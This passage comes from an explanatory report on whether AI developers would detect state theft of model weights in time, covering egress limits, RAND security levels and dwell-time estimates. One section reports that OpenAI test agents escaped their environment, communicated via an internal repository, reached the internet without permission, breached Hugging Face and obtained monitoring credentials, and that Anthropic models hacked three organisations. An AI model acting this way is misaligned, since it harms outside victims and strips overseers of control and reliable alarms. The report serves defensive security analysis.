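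These measures were not meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, the intruders who matter most here. The company's security standard for that release covered criminals, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored groups. It also excluded employees with access to the weights who turn against the company. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to move the weights to an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction.

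#### A limit that works without detection

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues released a draft standard for defending against those stronger opponents, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They took the name from RAND's Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. They describe such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

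The standard would have developers keep their most important models in "weight enclaves", which are isolated areas inside an air-gapped network. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody detected the attempt. This is a much stronger aim than Anthropic's, since dwell time would no longer matter for thefts over the network.

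Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact cap on outgoing data to each developer, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long the developer wants to hold out. Volt Typhoon's longest intrusions lasted at least five years. For the theft of Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights to take that long, the cap would have to be about 79 kilobits per second, or 0.85 GB a day. That is enough to send about 28,000 customers ten uncompressed pages of text each per day. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the American research institute MIRI, gives an even lower rate of 5 kilobits per second, at which copying a model with 70 billion parameters takes over three years. Copying Kimi K3 at that rate would take 79 years.

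The approach works only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers need other controls when they are not. The approach also hinders training a model across several data centres, which normally have to exchange large amounts of data constantly. The standard requires each enclave to fit in one building and any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted storage devices, which they concede may make such training infeasible.

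#### RAND's data centres with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building designed from the start only to run a finished model. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. An intruder who sent a command in through a diode could not receive the reply through the same one. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended.

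A data centre that sends a model's answers to users needs at least one outbound link, so a data diode does not by itself keep the weights in. But with a diode, the defenders know exactly which link leads out and can concentrate their limits and checks on it.

The design is less convenient to use. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access among its constraints, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk given by a RAND researcher and a security consultant a few months earlier. Their data centre has no networking and very few people on site, and its users must accept delays and interruptions. They argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, which is what most developers do, can improve security only to a limited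 extent.

RAND believes developers could build such a data centre now with proven technology, but its proposal still needs detailed design and prototypes. The data centre would also protect only the copy of the model inside it. The researchers who trained the model need to change their software constantly, so they could hardly work in a building where the software is fixed, and a thief could try to steal the weights from them instead.

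### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

How much a limit helps depends on what defenders can do with the extra time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases.

| Kind of theft | Duration | What it means for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Too short for people to intervene | Only automatic measures can stop it |
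| Intermediate | Days or weeks | A response team can detect it and may be able to stop it |
| Slow | Months or years | The model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it |

At 1 gigabit per second, the theft of a terabyte is fast unless a security team is watching closely. At 10 megabits per second it is intermediate, and at 1 megabit per second it is slow. The relevant speed is the total for the whole data centre, because a limit on each server could still allow a fast theft if the intruder controlled thousands of servers.

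Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to slow thefts down without cutting off customers. In their system, a separate, trusted server repeats some of the model's work and checks whether the responses sent to customers are ones that the model would have produced. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic without being detected. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model undetected, with 1,000 GB of traffic a day, would then take more than 200 days instead of one, though a thief willing to risk being caught could go faster. (The paper gives the traffic in "Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the result is correct only for gigabytes.)

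Whether a slow theft is harmless depends on why the thief wants the model. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3 secret, a thief who began copying its 1.56 TB at 1 megabit per second on 27 July 2026, the day the company actually published the weights, would have finished around 18 December. That is about six weeks after the weights of the improved K3.1 Pro came out, so a competitor would have gained little from the copy. But a government that wanted the model to develop weapons or break into networks might not mind that a better one existed, as long as the stolen one was good enough for the job and came without restrictions.

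### Thefts that network limits do not stop

Kimi K3 would fit on a single 2 TB portable drive. Someone who carried that drive out of the building and across town in an hour would move the weights at an average of about 3.5 gigabits per second, and no egress limit would slow them down. Strict limits may even create more opportunities for this kind of theft, because they force developers to move large files on storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encryption and physical safeguards for those transfers.

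Employees can help a thief willingly or under pressure. Anthropic's list of possible attacks includes breaking into offices to steal devices and coercing staff. Its main protection against a single disloyal or careless employee is to require a stated reason and a second person's approval for each request to access the weights. Permission then expires automatically. The draft SL5 standard goes further by requiring two people to be present in the most sensitive areas and background checks that become stricter as access increases. The draft says it is unclear whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

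Egress limits also don't protect small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, 100 megabytes of training code could be copied out in 13 minutes, and the signing key that Storm-0558 used against Microsoft's customers would take a fraction of a second. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets a developer has to protect, since a rival could use them to build a comparable model. A state that already has enough computing power might prefer to steal research and software rather than weights, and egress limits would not give defenders extra days or months to notice.

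## Would a state intruder be detected before the weights had left?

A state intruder would probably not be detected in time if it were as hard to detect as the spies in Mandiant's 2025 investigations and the AI developer were no better at detection than Mandiant's clients. Under those conditions, a thief who needed 16 days from break-in to the end of the copying would succeed about 91% of the time. With the median dwell time for Mandiant's whole caseload, defenders would detect slightly more than half of such thieves in time. A developer that closely watches the few ways out of its network could do better than either figure suggests, but no developer appears to have published data that would show whether it does.

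### The chance of detection before the copying ends

Suppose a state intruder takes 7 days to reach the weights and another 9 to copy one terabyte at 10 megabits per second. If dwell times are log-normal, the chance that defenders interrupt the theft is

*P* = *p* × Φ( ln((*a* + *c* − *r*) / *m*) / σ )

Here *a* is the time the intruder takes to reach the weights, and *c* is the time it takes to copy them. The defenders' reaction time, *r*, runs from detection until they cut the connection. *m* is the median dwell time, and *p* is the share of such intrusions that anybody ever detects.

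The next table uses σ = 1.5, the spread in Sophos' yearly data. It assumes that defenders eventually detect every intruder and react at once, so *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.

| Comparison group | Median dwell time | Chance of detection within 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos' MDR cases for 2024, without ransomware | 1 day | 97% |
| All of Mandiant's cases for 2025 | 14 days | 54% |
| Mandiant's espionage cases for 2025 | 122 days | 9% |
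| The famous state intrusions described earlier | 15 months | 1% |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row best describes a state intruder at an AI developer. The MDR cases probably include few spies, and the famous intrusions lasted unusually long. Mandiant's espionage cases are the closest match, but they leave out spies who were never detected. If half of all spies are never detected, the 9% falls to about 4%.

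Other changes matter less. With σ = 2, which fits Mandiant's caseload better, the chance of catching a spy in time rises from 9% to 15%, and the 54% barely changes. The espionage median is uncertain. A median of two months would raise the 9% to 19%, and one of seven months would lower it to 4%.

The speed of the copying makes a much bigger difference.

| Time to copy 1 TB | Median of 14 days | Median of 122 days | Median of 122 days, but half never detected |
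|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 33% | 3% | 1% |
| 9 days | 54% | 9% | 4% |
| 93 days | 90% | 45% | 22% |
| 5 years | Over 99% | 96% | 48% |

The last column can never exceed 50%, because extra time doesn't help against an intruder nobody would ever detect. Slowing the copying helps against such an intruder only if the model loses its value before the copy is complete.

Defenders also need time to react. If they take three days to confirm the intrusion and cut the connection, they must detect it by day 13, which lowers the 54% to 48% and the 9% to 7%. The delay has a larger effect when the copying is fast. With a 2.2-hour transfer, the 33% falls to 21%. Organisations in IBM's survey took a mean of 64 days to contain a breach, and at that pace they could not stop a 16-day theft even if they detected it on the first day. But cutting one outbound connection should be much quicker than removing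 an intruder from an entire network, provided that somebody has the authority to do it at any hour.

The formula ignores what the intruder does each day, so it can overestimate or underestimate the chance of detection. A spy who takes 60 days to reach the weights instead of 7 probably does so because fewer and quieter steps are harder to notice, yet the formula raises the chance of detection to 35% for the slower spy. Copying a terabyte is more conspicuous than reading somebody's email, so a thief may be much easier to detect during the copying than Mandiant's median implies.

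A developer can exploit this with an alarm on outgoing traffic. Suppose the alarm interrupts half of all thefts in time, whether or not the defenders would have noticed the intruder anyway. The chance of stopping the spy then rises from 9% to 54%. If the alarm interrupts 90% of thefts, general dwell-time figures hardly matter, because the chance is 91% with a median dwell time of 122 days and 95% with a median of 14.

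A state can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 54% chance of being detected and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is about 85%. With a 91% chance of detection, it is still about a quarter. A developer that detects the first attempt should be more alert afterwards, so the real chances of theft are probably lower, but a detection rate that is adequate for one attempt can still be too low for several.

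### How an AI developer differs from a typical client

A leading AI developer, unlike the small manufacturers common among Sophos' clients, can afford round-the-clock analysts, better logs and its own red team, all of which should shorten dwell time.

Model weights are also unusually convenient to guard. RAND points out in its 2024 report that people use them constantly but rarely need to read the whole file. A developer can give researchers an interface that runs the model and returns its answers without letting them copy it. Any attempt to read all the weights is then suspicious, whoever's account it comes from. A manufacturer can't treat its files this way, because its staff have to open them to do their jobs.

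But the weights may be in more places than this suggests. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers, and installations run by another organisation. An intruder who finds one forgotten copy with weaker protection can bypass good security everywhere else, so RAND treats tracking every copy as a prerequisite for many other measures.

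Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. If an intruder has a 0.5% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others, the chance of taking over at least one is 10% with 20 accounts and 99% with 1,000.

Ordinary research work also makes intruders harder to detect. Researchers start new servers, install unfamiliar software and move huge files every day, so activity that would alarm a bank's security team may be routine at an AI developer. AI agents also make intruders harder to spot, because they try unusual ways of completing a task.

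The attacker is also likely to be more capable than those in Mandiant's espionage cases. RAND distinguishes the standard operations of leading state groups, which the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year, from the handful that a state gives top priority. For a top-priority operation, a state can assign a dedicated team to study one target and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. Mandiant's cases are probably mostly standard operations, but the theft of a leading model could well be a top priority.

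State groups are also improving their methods. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports Google's finding that Chinese hackers have begun running AI inside their victims' networks, which helps them stay hidden.

The 9% figure is probably too pessimistic for a standard espionage operation against a developer that guards its weights well, but it could easily be too optimistic for a top-priority operation. Mandiant's data are of little use for estimating how much too optimistic.

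### Known incidents at AI developers

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI does not appear to have published exact dates for the break-in or its detection.

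Faster detection might not have saved much in that case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An intruder can read a valuable idea in a forum within minutes. Such ideas are worth stealing because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

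Dwell time does not apply to two leaks of model weights, because neither involved an intruder. In 2023 somebody with legitimate access passed on Meta's LLaMA model, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked one of its models.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to solve a hacking test and no state was involved, but the case shows how long two AI companies took to recognise an intruder. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and three accounts of the incident: *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face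 Incident in Plain English* (Dubach).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using an internal software repository as a message board, and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the message board, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| Early July | Agents compromise the repository and cause an outage |
| 9 July | Agents begin the attack outside OpenAI |
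| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices what its agents have done |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face acted quickly compared with the victims of the state intrusions described earlier, where the quickest detection took nine days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security signals helped to flag the intrusion. The company cut off the agents about two days after they entered its production systems. By then, Sabin reports, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents arrived on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches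 a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts used to wait longer.

OpenAI was much slower, noticing the attack ten days after it began and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The delay was 22 days if counted from the alert of 27 June, six days more than the 16-day theft in the calculation would have needed. OpenAI's monitoring tool had worked, but the people who handled the alert decided that nothing needed to stop.

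A state intruder would probably have been harder to notice. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), and a careful spy would make far fewer mistakes. But OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack something, so they had an innocent explanation for strange behaviour that they would not have for a stranger's login. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do.

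On 19 July the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, in which case the developer could no longer rely on its alarms.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. According to PBS, it found that its models had hacked into three other organisations. Anthropic apparently learned of these intrusions only because it went back to look, like the researchers who searched Symantec's old records for zero-day attacks.

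Intruders can also attack a developer through its suppliers, whose networks the developer's own monitoring would not normally cover. CAIS, an American AI safety organisation, describes a wave of attacks in 2026 on software that the AI industry uses. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. Other hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic.

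### Is better detection enough?

Security firms argue, with good reason, that faster detection and response can close the gap between intruders and defenders. Most intrusions consist of familiar steps that leave evidence in the victim's logs, and Sophos' figures suggest that monitoring shortens dwell time. AI can also make defenders faster. Hugging Face used a language model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. A developer can also buy better monitoring without changing how its researchers work.

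The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, but it wrote this after the attack was public. Even when a rule matches a known attack, somebody may dismiss the alert, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

Another argument for detection is that the weights are a very large file, which an intruder has to move through one of a small number of exits. The intruder may exploit unknown software flaws, log in with genuine passwords and use malware that no product recognises, but defenders do not need to recognise these tools if they can count the bytes leaving. They can also plant decoy files that nobody has a reason to open and set an alarm for any access. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that such measures, which belong to the third of RAND's five security levels, would be enough against any attacker.

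The weakness of this argument is that the thief can respond by copying more slowly, compressing the weights, hiding them in ordinary traffic or interfering with the system that counts the bytes. So a developer that reliably detects careless thieves may still miss the few who matter most.

RAND therefore does not rely on detection alone against states. Its five levels describe the security needed to stop increasingly capable attackers.

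| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Storage on servers only, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, and automatic detection of unusual behaviour |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and monitoring logs protected by hardware |
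| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Software limits are not enough at SL4, because RAND assumes that a state may know of many secret software flaws and could use them to switch the limits off. A limit built into hardware still works after an intruder has taken over the software. RAND keeps detection at this level but adds other barriers, with four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would get through four layers and one in 256 through eight. The layers are much less useful if one weakness lets an intruder through several of them, as when the monitoring tool's credentials are among other stolen secrets.

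RAND's strongest evidence against relying on detection comes from national security experts, many of whom said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. But governments keep many discoveries secret, so the victims may have detected some of these attacks. RAND also writes that most advanced intruders remain for years before discovery, but the study it cites measured how long secret software flaws last, not dwell time.

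Some of RAND's experts considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. The experts even disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 could not yet be achieved, but the data centres with one-way links that it proposed in 2026 are meant to reach it.

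For top-priority state operations, the case for physical limits is stronger. A developer can calculate how long a hardware limit would delay a thief and test whether the hardware enforces it. It has no comparable way to calculate its chance of detecting a state team that has never attacked it before. As the earlier tests showed, even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a miss rate of 26%. Detection is still needed to catch intruders during the delay and to catch thefts that bypass the network.

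A state can also obtain some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. US agencies have warned that Chinese companies are using distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of an American one (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The result isn't an exact copy, but the company needs no foothold in the developer's network, so there is no intrusion to detect.

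### What developers say about state intruders

In their safety frameworks, developers say which attackers they plan for but little about how quickly they would detect one. Anthropic's 2025 protections were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, a developer with only SL3 security is not ready for a leading state group.

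Planning for criminals but not for states may no longer make sense. Anthropic (2026) writes in its September threat report that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. The report describes individual criminals, a politically motivated hacker and a state spy who each attacked many victims. If criminals now have some of a state's abilities, SL3 is harder to achieve than it was in 2024. Criminals' and states' dwell times may still differ, because a criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, which reveals the intrusion.

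OpenAI plans to add monitoring and alerts to its research network, test its security automatically and centralise incident response. It also says the guardrails on its production systems would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was monitoring its released models more closely than its tests of a stronger, unreleased model, which a state intruder might well prefer.

None of these statements includes a detection rate or a typical detection time. A developer may fear that publishing these figures would help intruders, and bad figures would embarrass it. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer's chance of detecting a spy in time is closer to 9% or 90%.

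### Would developers have to report a theft?

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models adopted in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A state intruder that copied a model would normally injure nobody, at least not at first, so this clause would not require the developer to report the theft.

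Another clause covers more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, but only if it results from an incident in which a model itself does something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An ordinary theft by human spies would not qualify, however valuable the weights were.

Even the thefts that developers must report would produce little usable data. The state's form must include the date of the incident, but the law does not require separate dates for the break-in and its detection, so readers could learn the dwell time only if the developer chose to include it in the description. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a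 developer's cybersecurity or national security.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These rules could expose a developer that promises monitoring it does not have, but the law does not require anyone to publish how well the monitoring works.

The European Union asks for more. According to CSET, an American research centre, its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP. The code explicitly counts the exfiltration of model weights as such a breach, even if no one is hurt. Under the code, reports should also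 include the start and end dates of each incident, or the best available estimates, which is much closer to what a study of dwell time would need.

However, Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. Constantin points out that European rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blames for most of the Hugging Face attack. If they don't, they may not cover the theft of such a model either. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so researchers can use the dates only if the office publishes them.

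The number of cases would also be small. Suppose ten developers reported every theft they detected, and none reported any for five years. By the same calculation as for red team tests, after those 50 developer-years the yearly chance that a developer's weights are stolen and it detects the theft could still be almost 6%. The reports would not include thefts that nobody noticed.
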